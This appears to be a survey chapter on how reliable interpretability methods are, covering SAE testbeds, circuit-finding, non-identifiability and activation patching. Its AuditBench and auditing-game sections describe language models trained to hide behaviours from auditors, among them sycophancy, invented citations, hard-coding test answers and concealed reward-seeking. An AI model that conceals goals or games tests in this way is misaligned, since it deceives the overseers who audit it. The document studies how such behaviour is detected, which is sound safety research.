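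Researchers can also use artificial data to test the scores they rely on when they have no ground truth. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a test with 35 SAEs trained on the SynthSAEBench data, three deliberately broken SAEs, and an "oracle" that is given the true features. Two of the broken SAEs have random weights, and the third has its feature directions shuffled. If a score doesn't rank the oracle near the top and the broken SAEs near the bottom, it is a poor guide to whether an SAE has found the true features.

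### A language model designed to be readable

Artificial activations contain no language or computation. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) instead uses a small language model trained on children's stories. Each of the model's five layers has a block of 8,192 neurons, and only the eight most active can contribute to the output for each token. Every neuron adds its own fixed vector, so the block's output is always a sum of at most eight known vectors. SAEs and transcoders are supposed to find this kind of decomposition.

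They trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, giving each the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. For each true vector, they measured the cosine similarity to the closest learned vector. The average was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The transcoder stayed ahead when they changed the sparsity or used other designs, so its lead doesn't depend on exactly matching the form of the block it was copying. They suggest that an SAE can reproduce the output with convenient but false features, whereas a transcoder also has to learn which inputs produce which outputs.

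Neither number is very high. In 256 dimensions, the closest of 8,192 random directions would have a similarity of about 0.24, so the SAE gets less than a third of the way from chance to a perfect match, and the transcoder a little over 60%. The averages don't show how the errors are distributed. The transcoder could have matched about 60% of the vectors exactly and the rest no better than chance, or it could have matched all of them roughly. An auditor would want to know which of these happened, and whether the worst matches were the rare neurons.

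The construction gives the vectors but not their meanings. To show that the neurons are readable, the researchers had a language model describe 100 of them and tested the descriptions on new text. The descriptions scored 0.866, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model that predicts text equally well. As the results from random networks showed, such a score can be high for neurons that respond to a single word, so it is weaker evidence than the known vectors.

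The circuits are not known in advance either. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the researchers found 11 neurons that were enough on their own to preserve 95% of the model's probability for "eat". Removing them cut that probability to a fifth of its normal value. This is good evidence that the neurons matter, but it comes from the same kind of intervention that circuit-discovery methods use. The Sparse Transformer therefore provides known correct answers for features but not for circuits.

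### Hidden behaviours for auditors to find

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden goal or behaviour and another team tries to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a model they had trained to pursue high reward-model scores and conceal this. Three of the four teams of human auditors found the objective. This is encouraging, but three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. All four teams also studied the same model, and auditors can't repeat the game once they know the answer.

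In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the game repeatable by using an AI agent as the auditor. They gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or inventing citations. They instilled each behaviour with either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. Then they trained the models not to confess, either with example answers that kept the behaviour secret or with those examples plus a penalty for confessing. These combinations produced 56 models.

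The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After its investigation it made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each model and tool. The table gives some of the overall success rates.

| Agent's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3% |
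| Chat and prefilling, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Chat and user-message sampling, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Chat and text completion, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |

Honesty steering changes the model's activations in a direction associated with honest answers. It made the results worse because the steered models often claimed faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. The three best tools don't examine the model's internals. One writes the start of the model's reply, another has the model write the user's next message, and the third has it continue plain text. A second language model supplies many different prompts for each.

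The agent's success depended as much on how Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models as on which tool it used. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that learned from documents and received the milder training against confession. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on models that learned from demonstrations and received the stronger training. Tools that read or change activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% in the easier group, but lowered it by an average of 3.8 points in the harder group. A researcher who tested these tools only on the easier models would have concluded that they help.

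These figures measure the agent and the tool together. An SAE raised the agent's successes on one model biased against AI regulation from 1 to 8 runs out of 16. On models that cheat at programming tasks by hard-coding the answers to tests, the SAE also showed relevant features, about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code, and the audit failed. A more capable agent might have understood the clue, so the results don't set a limit on what SAEs can reveal.

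The success rate is also a poor measure of false alarms, because the agent can make nine wrong guesses and still succeed. An auditor who knew the list of 14 behaviours could name ten at random and be right 71% of the time without examining the model. The real agent didn't have the list, but anyone using the agent on a new model would want to know how often it reports a hidden behaviour in a model that has none. Testing that would require models that have been through similar training without acquiring a hidden behaviour.

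### From testbed to detection curve

Most of these studies report one score for each method. To find a failure boundary, researchers need to vary the difficulty of the target and see where the method stops finding it. The procedure resembles the one for cracks, with a property such as a feature's frequency in place of crack length:

1. Decide what counts as finding the feature, for example a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the true direction.
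2. Plant features at many frequencies, with most of them in the range where the method sometimes succeeds, and keep everything else the same.
3. Run the whole method several times and plot the share of features it finds at each frequency.
4. Run it on data without the planted features to count false alarms.
5. Mark the frequency at which the lower confidence limit on the recovery rate falls below what the user needs.

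The artificial data from Korznikov and colleagues allow a rough version of this. They spread the frequencies of 3,200 features evenly on a logarithmic scale, from about one activation in 316,000 to one in 16. The SAEs recovered almost only the most frequent features, so the total recovered indicates roughly where each design's curve drops. If we treat the drop as a sharp cut-off at frequency *f*, the share recovered is

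(−1.2 − log₁₀ *f*) / 4.3,

because the logarithms of the frequencies run from −5.5 to −1.2. A recovery of 8%, typical of three of the designs, puts the cut-off at about one activation in 35. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43%, which puts its cut-off at about one in 1,100.

A second experiment provides a partial check on these estimates. Every feature was active once in 160 activations, which by these estimates is too rare for the first three designs but common enough for TopK. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, and the other designs recovered almost none (BatchTopK found 3 out of 3,200). The check is only partial because changing all the frequencies at once also changes how the features compete, but the agreement suggests that the estimates are not far off for this testbed.

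A feature active once in 10,000 activations would be beyond both cut-offs, so its absence from an SAE would be almost no evidence that the model lacked it. The boundary depends on how often the feature occurs in the SAE's training data, so researchers who know what they are looking for may be able to move it by adding text they expect to activate the feature.

An SAE can also learn a feature's direction but miss some of the times the feature is active. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the strengths of their features more variable, the SAEs learned the directions better, but their F1 scores fell because weak activations were hard to distinguish from the overlap between other features. A user who wants to monitor a model therefore needs a second curve, with activation strength on the horizontal axis.

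In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this in a real language model, GPT-2. They studied TopK SAEs, which keep only the *k* highest-scoring features for each input and set the rest to zero. They paraphrased texts and checked whether the features active on the original were still active on the paraphrase. For rare features, the proportion that stayed active fell from 0.645 with *k* = 32 to 0.591 with *k* = 64 and 0.497 with *k* = 128. The number of features in the dictionary made little difference. As *k* rose, the SAEs reproduced the activations more accurately, so here too the usual measure of quality improved as reliability got worse.

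Whether an active feature disappears in the paraphrase depends mostly on how close its score is to the cut-off for the top *k*. Among the active features nearest the cut-off, 94.1% disappeared, compared with 0.6% of those farthest above it. Reliability rises steeply with distance above the cut-off. Some of the decline in average stability as *k* grows may come from which features are included in the average. A larger *k* admits weaker activations, which were always more likely to disappear, so the average can fall even if the strong activations are as stable as before.

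Huang and colleagues did not plant any features, so their curve measures consistency rather than correctness. A false feature could survive every paraphrase and, as they acknowledge, a genuine feature for a particular word should disappear when a paraphrase removes that word. Running the same test on artificial activations with planted features, using small random changes in place of paraphrases, would show how closely consistency tracks correctness.

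Nobody seems to have drawn a full detection curve for hidden behaviours, but AuditBench's method could be adapted to produce one. Its demonstration-trained models each learned from 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour and 3,000 that didn't. Researchers could train models with 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 demonstrations, measure how often each model shows the behaviour, and plot the auditor's success against that rate. This would be expensive because, by the 29-out-of-29 rule, showing that an auditor finds at least 90% of behaviours of a given strength requires testing it on 29 models without a miss.

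### The trade-off between realism and certainty

All these testbeds trade realism against certainty about the right answer. Researchers can't be sure that a realistically trained network learned the algorithm they expected. They know the answer if they force the network to use a particular algorithm, but real networks may not use such algorithms or learn them in that way. Tracr gives complete certainty about the algorithm, but its networks are very unrealistic. AuditBench's models are much more realistic, but researchers know only how they behave, not which components produce the behaviour. The models can therefore test whether an auditor finds a secret loyalty, but not whether a circuit diagram of it is right.

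Supporters of testbeds reply that a researcher who has one mainly needs to ask whether it is realistic enough, instead of considering every way a method might go wrong. This is a real gain, and realism can be partly tested. When Gupta and colleagues removed the components that ACDC had rejected, accuracy in their networks changed much as it did in naturally trained ones. The match was less close for Tracr's networks. But the natural networks were small and performed the same simple tasks, so the comparison doesn't cover large language models.

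Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue instead that an SAE that fails on their data is unlikely to work on a real model, because their data satisfy the main assumption behind SAEs, that features are directions which add together. This argument requires their test to be easier than a real model in every way that matters, but by their own calculation it is harder in at least one. Its features overlap more than trillions of features would in a modern large model, which has many more dimensions. The overlap is even greater in the data of Korznikov and colleagues, which have 3,200 features in only 100 dimensions. Some of the failures in both studies might therefore disappear in a bigger model.

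Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also note that their data reproduce several patterns seen in real models, such as Matryoshka's good features and poor reconstruction. This is reassuring but not a strong test of realism. The same overall ranking appeared when they changed how strongly features were correlated, how often they were active and how deep the hierarchies went, so the ranking can't show which of these settings are realistic.

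A more practical answer is to use many testbeds that are unrealistic in different ways. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend this because nobody knows which kind of training best resembles the models that auditors will face, and a method that works on every kind is more likely to work on those models than one that works on a single kind. In their results, the second kind of training exposed weaknesses that the first had hidden. Using varied testbeds also makes a single overall score less useful as a target for developers, who could raise it by improving only on the easy models.

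The testbeds all share a flaw, however varied they are. Every AuditBench model got its behaviour from brief extra training on one topic, which Sheshadri and colleagues say changes a small and fairly readable part of the network. A behaviour that developed gradually in ordinary training could be harder to find, and no one has a confirmed example of a naturally deceptive model for comparison. But the auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that often used its tools badly, and a stronger one would probably find more. The 22.2% success rate on the hardest models could therefore be higher or lower than the rate in a real audit.

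## When do incompatible explanations fit equally well?

An SAE that misses a rare feature may find it after training on more text that contains the feature, but more data doesn't reduce every kind of error. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Someone who looks at them, picks them up and weighs them will find no difference, however many times they repeat the weighing, but would find one by using a magnet.

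Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough evidence of the available kind would determine it. An interpretability result is non-identifiable when several incompatible explanations fit equally well with all the evidence a method can gather. More data of the same kind never distinguish between these explanations, whereas in the Felsenstein zone more data made biologists more confident in the wrong evolutionary tree. The choice between the explanations therefore depends on something else, such as the order in which an algorithm tests a network's components. A researcher can move this boundary only with a new kind of evidence or an extra assumption.

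### Two paths to one output

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example small enough to check by hand. A network's input *X* is 0 or 1. Two internal components, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. The output therefore always equals *X*.

Suppose a researcher wants to know which components of a network produce its output. She removes component A by setting it to 0, and the output stays the same because component B still carries the input. She restores A and removes B, and the output again stays the same. If she scores each component by how much removing it changes the output, both score zero, although removing both would break the network.

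She could instead look for a circuit, and accept any that still gives the right output when she removes everything outside it. A alone, B alone, and A and B together all pass this test. All three agree with the network on both possible inputs, so more runs would not rule any of them out.

To tell the circuits apart, she has to put A and B into combinations that never occur in normal use and compare the network's output with each circuit's prediction. A circuit that omits a component implies that changing that component has no effect. The table shows the outputs.

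| | *X* = 1 | *X* = 1, A set to 0 | *X* = 1, B set to 0 | *X* = 0, A set to 1 | *X* = 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Setting A to 1 when *X* is 0 rules out the circuit with only B, and setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A. The two removals would also have given her the answer, but she missed it because she used them to rank the components rather than to test each circuit's predictions.

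Setting A to 1 is a form of activation patching, since it is equivalent to copying A from a run in which *X* was 1. How important A looks depends on the direction of the copying. Copying A from a run with *X* = 0 into a run with *X* = 1 leaves the output unchanged, so A looks unimportant, but copying it the other way flips the output, so A looks decisive.

Language models have similar redundancy. In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported the hydra effect, in which removing an apparently important component changes little because other components compensate. Some of these backups are inactive until the first component is removed. These are harder to detect than B, which is always active, because a researcher may not know which interventions would reveal them.

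### Queries, explanations and errors

The same work generalises the example by describing any interpretability task with three ingredients:

- a distribution *μ* of queries about the network, such as "what is the output if *X* is 0 and A is set to 1?";
- a class of allowed explanations, such as all circuits or all linear probes;
- a measure *D* of the error between the network's answer to a query and the explanation's answer.

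The risk of an explanation *e* is its average error over the queries,

*L*(*e*) = E[*D*(*q*(*N*), *S*ₑ(*q*))],

where *q* is a query drawn from *μ*, *q*(*N*) is the network's answer and *S*ₑ(*q*) is the answer that follows from *e*. The task is identifiable if exactly one allowed explanation has the lowest risk, ignoring any differences that the researcher agreed in advance to treat as unimportant.

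Suppose *X* is 1 half the time in the two-path network. If the researcher asks only about ordinary runs, all three circuits have a risk of 0, and an empty circuit, which always outputs 0, has a risk of 0.5. Now suppose half her queries are about ordinary runs and the rest are split equally among setting A to 0, A to 1, B to 0 and B to 1. The circuit with only A is wrong half the time when A is set to 0 and half the time when B is set to 1, so its risk is ⅛ × ½ + ⅛ × ½, or 0.125. The circuit with only B has the same risk, and the circuit with both still has a risk of 0.

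Adding queries can shrink the set of exact solutions but never enlarge it, because an explanation that answers every query on a list correctly also answers every query on any part of that list. Allowing more kinds of explanation has the opposite effect. The rule about queries applies only when at least one allowed explanation is exactly right. If all of them are approximations, a new query can make two explanations fit equally well when one had clearly fit better.

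The framework also distinguishes four kinds of failure, all of which can occur in the two-path network:

- Estimation error comes from limited data or from chance differences in the procedure. If the researcher tries four inputs and all happen to be 0, even the empty circuit looks perfect. More data would correct this.
- Misspecification means that even the best allowed explanation fits poorly. If she allows only circuits with one component, the lowest risk on the wider set of queries is 0.125, and more data would only measure that figure more precisely.
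- Non-identifiability is the three-way tie on ordinary runs.
- A mismatch between measure and claim occurs when a correct measurement answers a different question. A probe can read the output from A with perfect accuracy, but this doesn't show that the network needs A.

Joshi and colleagues describe how claims can go beyond the evidence even when researchers use interventions. If changing a layer's activations changes how often a language model refuses requests, a researcher can conclude that those activations influence refusal on the prompts she tested, but not that she has found the only refusal mechanism or that her intervention will work against a new way of getting around the model's refusals.

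When a task is non-identifiable, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit equally well. For the two-path network before the interventions, that would mean reporting that either path is enough and that the evidence doesn't show which path or paths the network uses.

### Counting explanations in tiny networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations that fit a trained network equally well, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit in it on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they found an average of 535.8 ways to treat its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the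 neurons' activations, or 45,543 in total.

They also started with two algorithms for XOR and searched the network for places where the algorithms' intermediate steps might be. They tested each placement with the interchange interventions that Gupta and colleagues used for training, making the same swap in the algorithm and in the network. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the proportion of swaps after which the two outputs match. Méloux and colleagues found 159 placements with a perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm.

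As the two hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

The circuit counts partly reflect a weak test. Méloux and colleagues removed everything outside a circuit and checked its output, and all three circuits in the two-path network pass this test. Some of the 85 would probably fail if they also had to predict the effect of changing a neuron they omit. The 159 placements passed a stricter test, but XOR has only four possible inputs, so apart from random noise there are only 16 ordered pairs of runs to swap between. A richer task would allow many more swaps. The number of explanations fell when Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute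 up to four logic gates at once, perhaps because it had less spare capacity for each.

Size alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. A larger network, with two layers of 128 neurons, was trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers were small enough to search and contained 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could connect to each of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

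Researchers have also published conflicting explanations without setting out to find them. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites two research groups that studied the same algorithmic task and produced contradictory explanations of the same model, both apparently valid.

One response is to check an explanation's intermediate steps as well as its output. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, point out that IIA doesn't directly compare these steps with the network's. They propose testing each step both separately and in sequence, because small errors can build up from one step to the next. This would expose an explanation that gets the right output through the wrong intermediate steps. But it can't distinguish between the two explanations of the two-path network if the researcher tests only ordinary inputs. On those inputs,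 "A copies the input, and the output copies A" is correct at every step, and so is the same explanation with B. Palumbo and colleagues say that their conditions are necessary but may not always be sufficient.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

The steps of an algorithm may not correspond to individual neurons. Researchers therefore often transform a layer's activations with an alignment map, swap part of the result between runs, and reverse the transformation. Most researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations, because they assume that networks store information along directions in activation space. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the map can be any reversible function.

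They proved that a perfect map then exists between any network and any algorithm that meet five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activations that would produce it.
4. The algorithm's steps can be assigned to parts of the network in an order that matches the network's own.
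5. The network solves the task.

The algorithm has to give the same outputs as the network, but it can compute them in a completely different way. Roughly speaking, the theorem holds because an unrestricted map can act as an enormous lookup table. Each input still produces different activations at every layer, so the map can identify the input and compute the algorithm's intermediate values. After a swap, it can look up a pattern of activations that makes the rest of the network give the required answer. The map can therefore carry out the algorithm itself, and the network only has to preserve enough information for the map to use. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

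The theorem proves only that such a map exists, not that training can find it, so experiments with small Pythia language models tested this. The models had to complete sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find something and Kristi gives it to the other person. The algorithm first works out the order of the names and then chooses "Juana". With a flexible nonlinear map, it matched randomly initialised models of every size perfectly. It also matched trained versions of the two smallest models, which never learned the task, though less accurately. These models fail the fifth condition, so the theorem doesn't cover them, and the only evidence that the algorithm can match them is experimental.

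The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps. A nonlinear map with eight layers gave a nearly perfect IIA throughout training, including before the first step. Linear maps came close only when the model was fully trained. The linear result is therefore evidence of what the model learned, whereas the nonlinear result would have been the same if the model had learned nothing.

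In practice, even the flexible maps didn't fit every algorithm. On a task that involved comparing vectors, IIA for one algorithm stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect their nonlinear map was too small.

Restricting the maps makes a high IIA informative again, but its meaning then depends on the restriction. A high IIA with a linear map supports the algorithm only if we assume that the network stores the algorithm's steps linearly. A low IIA could mean that the algorithm is wrong or that the network stores the steps in some other way. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be. Researchers can at least report the IIA for several levels of map complexity to show how much the result depends on a powerful map.

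### The dispute over subspace patching

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that linear methods can mislead too. They studied subspace patching, which changes a layer's activations along only one or a few directions. Their simplest example is a network that takes a number *x*, computes three hidden values (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs twice the second plus the third, so its output is *x*. Only the third value carries the input to the output. The first varies with the input but has no connection to the output, and the second, which they call dormant, could affect the output but is always 0.

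Suppose a researcher runs the network with *x* = 1 and patches in activations from a run with *x* = 5. Replacing the third value changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5, as expected. Patching along the diagonal between the first two values instead adds 2 to each, because the first value differs by 4 between the runs and the second doesn't differ. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1, which is also 5. She might conclude that the diagonal direction carries the input, but the patch only worked because it used variation in the disconnected first value to activate the dormant second one.

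Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on a similar task with names. They searched a layer that earlier work had found to contribute little. Patching a direction they found there reduced the model's preference for the correct name by an average of 46.7%, while patching the whole layer increased that preference by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that couldn't affect the layer's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. By contrast, patching a direction in the residual stream, which carries information between layers, reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to make the model favour the wrong name on average. After a similar removal, that direction still reduced the preference by 127.5%.

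They expect such illusions to be common because at least three quarters of the dimensions in that GPT-2 layer are disconnected from its output. They also show that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a common technique for editing a fact in a model. This could explain why such edits sometimes work in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that this definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations, so the test can reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. Wu and colleagues attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the method. They also argued, according to Méloux and colleagues, that an explanation is useful if it lets researchers predict and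 manipulate the model.

The objection to the definition is sound, at least for the toy network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating its hidden coordinates can make the "illusory" direction take the place of the genuine one, so the labels depend on treating the three original values as special. In GPT-2, a similar rotation would have to mix separate parts of the model, which makes the labels less arbitrary. But another explanation fits the GPT-2 results. The layer could contain two signals about the names that normally cancel each other out, and the patch could disturb only one of them. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely because the same coincidence would have to occur in many layers. That seems reasonable, but the patching results alone don't exclude it.

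Much of the disagreement goes away once the claim is specific. A direction that reliably changes the model's answer is good enough for an engineer who only wants to change the answer, whatever the model normally uses that direction for. But the drop from 46.7% to 13.5% is strong evidence that the model normally stores the order of the names mostly elsewhere.

### What an attribution score leaves open

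Non-identifiability also limits feature attribution, which includes saliency maps and other methods that score each part of an input. Many of these methods are designed to be complete, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for some baseline, such as a blank image. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2024 result by Blair Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can satisfy certain intuitive requirements across broad classes of models. They proved that methods which are complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at some questions about how a model responds to changes in a feature. (A method is linear if its scores for the sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each.)

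A model with a single feature shows how completeness can hide the answer. Compare

*f*(*x*) = *x* and *g*(*x*) = 3*x* − 2*x*².

The models *f* and *g* both output 0 at a baseline of *x* = 0 and 1 at *x* = 1. With only one feature, completeness forces the score at *x* = 1 to be 1 for both models. But increasing *x* slightly from there raises *f* and lowers *g*, so a user can't tell from the score which way the output will move.

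Despite the theorem, a user can still answer the question by running the models at *x* = 1.1, which gives 1.1 for *f* and 0.88 for *g*. A plain gradient also answers it, with slopes of 1 and −1, but it isn't complete and doesn't show how far the output has moved from the baseline. Even the complete score would be enough if the user knew that the model was linear. The theorem rules out relying on one score for every question about every model, but it allows methods designed for a specific question or a narrower class of models.

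### Is there one true explanation?

Some researchers hold the realist view that a network runs a particular algorithm, whether or not anyone can identify it. The two-path network fits this view well, because it used both paths all along and the right interventions showed this. Interpretability researchers are better placed than most scientists to find such interventions, because they can set any activation to any value. But realism doesn't help the researcher choose among the three circuits before she intervenes.

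She could also make a less detailed claim by treating A and B as a single variable that holds the input. Then "the network stores the input and copies it to the output" is correct even when she sets both components to a new value together. This claim avoids the tie, but she can't use it to predict what would happen if she changed A alone.

Simplicity is a worse criterion for this example. If she prefers the circuit with the fewest components, she rejects the only one that passes every intervention and is left with a tie between two wrong ones. Simplicity can't break that tie, because A and B are interchangeable. Méloux and colleagues likewise found that simplicity couldn't single out one explanation in their networks.

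It is also unclear how to measure simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the number of things an explanation mentions, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. These measures can give different results. If the network had a thousand copies of the input instead of two, an explanation that included them all would mention a thousand components, but a very short program could still express the rule that the output is 1 if any copy is 1. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also value explanations that predict new data. In the two-path network, this criterion works better than simplicity, provided the new data include interventions.

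Having several explanations is sometimes harmless. Méloux and colleagues mention Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world differently but make identical predictions. Likewise, having three circuits is harmless for someone who only wants to predict the network's output on ordinary inputs.

Incompatible explanations are no longer harmless if someone uses them to change the network. Suppose the output is a dangerous behaviour, and an engineer deletes A because the circuit with only A reproduced the behaviour perfectly. In the two-path network, the behaviour would continue and she would soon notice. But if B were a backup that became active only in rare situations, the behaviour could remain without appearing in her tests. Deleting both components works for all three circuits, so she can avoid this mistake without knowing which circuit is right, but she does need to know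 that the other two also fit.

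## How far does a finding hold when inputs or procedure change?

An engineer who deletes a component because of what she found on one set of prompts also assumes that the network uses the same components on other prompts, and that analysing the same prompts with slightly different settings would have identified the same components.

If only the analysis changes, the network still computes exactly what it did before, so a different finding must come from the method, or the two analyses must have measured different things. If the inputs change and the finding does too, the method may have failed, but the network may also be computing something different. A researcher who changes both the analysis and the inputs at once can't tell which of these happened.

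### One circuit, many scores

The most studied circuit in a language model is the one GPT-2 Small uses to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the right name. Kevin Wang and colleagues described the circuit in 2023 and reported that it recovered 87% of the model's performance. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) examines how much that score depends on how researchers measure it.

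Let *M* be the full model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John", and let *F* be the same difference after a researcher replaces every activation outside the circuit. The circuit's faithfulness score is *F*/*M*, as a percentage. A score of 100% means that the right name, "Mary", leads by as much as it does in the full model, and a score below zero means that the wrong name scores higher.

Wang and colleagues replaced each outside activation with its average over similar sentences that mention three different names. The score rose substantially when Miller and colleagues replaced individual connections instead of whole components, and fell when they used activations from a single other sentence instead of an average. Some reasonable combinations of choices gave scores above 100% or below zero. The combination that best matched the original hypothesis had a median score well over 100%.

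Even the order of the arithmetic affected the score. Suppose *M* is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and *F* is 3 and 2. Dividing the average *F* by the average *M* gives 100%, but dividing *F* by *M* for each prompt and then averaging gives 137.5%. The second calculation also gave much higher scores in GPT-2. Scores varied widely between prompts, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when *M* is close to zero. The circuit therefore matched the model on average but not on many of the prompts.

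Some of this disagreement is legitimate because the correct circuit depends on the intervention, even when researchers know exactly what program the network runs. For example, one network compiled with Tracr computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only each character's position in the sequence to an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens). These positions are the same for every input, so replacing the connection's activation with one from another input changes nothing, and by that test the connection doesn't belong in the circuit. Replacing the activation with zeros deprives the head of the positions, so under that intervention the connection does belong.

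Earlier researchers tested three circuit-finding algorithms, including ACDC, against the circuit that is correct when activations are replaced with zeros. The algorithms instead replaced activations with ones from other inputs, and all three seemed to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the algorithms to work on connections, then scored all three against the circuit that is correct for replacements from other inputs. All three recovered it perfectly.

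In the sentence about John and Mary, replacing activations with zeros also tests the parts of the model that determine that a name should come next. Replacing them with averages over similar sentences leaves those parts working. Both tests are useful if researchers specify which one they ran. It is harder to justify a finding that depends on the order of averaging, because changing the order doesn't test anything new about the network.

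### One network, many circuits

Researchers' choices also affect which circuit they find. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts. A typical search scores each connection on each prompt, averages the scores, and keeps the connections with the highest averages. In GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact patching score across prompts was about half its average score. For a popular gradient-based approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

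This makes it easy for a circuit search, which compares many connections, to choose the wrong ones near the cut-off. Suppose one connection has a true average score of 1.0 and another 0.9, and each has a standard deviation equal to its average. With 100 independent prompts, the weaker connection would have the higher measured average about 23% of the time, or about 7% if the standard deviations were half as large.

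Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on three language models and three tasks. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. They also measured circuit error, the proportion of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

| What changed between searches | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
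|---|---|---|
| Prompts resampled from one dataset | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets of the same general kind | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Prompts paraphrased | 0.799 | 0.150 |

For two circuits of equal size, an overlap of 0.561 means that they share about 72% of their connections. Comparisons between the rows are less reliable. The paraphrasing test left out one task, choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, and circuits for that task had very high errors in at least one model. Resampling also changed the circuits more than new datasets did, which is odd because new datasets of the same size should differ from one another at least as much as resamples do. The datasets may have differed in some other way.

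Changing the settings could have a larger effect. In one Llama model, Méloux and colleagues searched for the circuit that completes a date range with a later year. One group of settings produced a circuit with 28 connections and another produced one with 10. They shared only three connections, an overlap of 0.086. The difference in size explains part of the low overlap, which could not have exceeded 0.36 even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one. The two circuits had almost the same error, 0.19 and 0.20, so accuracy gave no reason to prefer either, which is another case of non-identifiability.

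Stable circuits can also be wrong. On the verb task, the same model's circuits overlapped much more (0.53 to 0.96 with a representative circuit), but all of them disagreed with the full model on about three quarters of the prompts.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resamplings. That seems a reasonable minimum, but it weights every connection equally, so a circuit could fail the test even if its most important part stayed the same. They tested one family of search methods, but argue that any method that averages variable scores and then applies a cut-off has the same problem.

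Feature attribution methods also often disagree about the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The paper traces much of the disagreement to choices that users rarely see, such as the baseline, the reference input that a method compares against. Integrated Gradients, for example, multiplies each pixel's score by its difference from the baseline. If the baseline is a black image, a black pixel always scores zero, even if the network used it to recognise a black cat.

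### When the network itself changes method

A finding that changes with the prompt may be correct for each prompt. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt in the task with two names. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits fell into two groups, depending on whether the right answer was the first or the second name. In Pythia-160M, they fell into more, smaller groups that depended on the wording, such as whether the sentence began with "While" or "Then".

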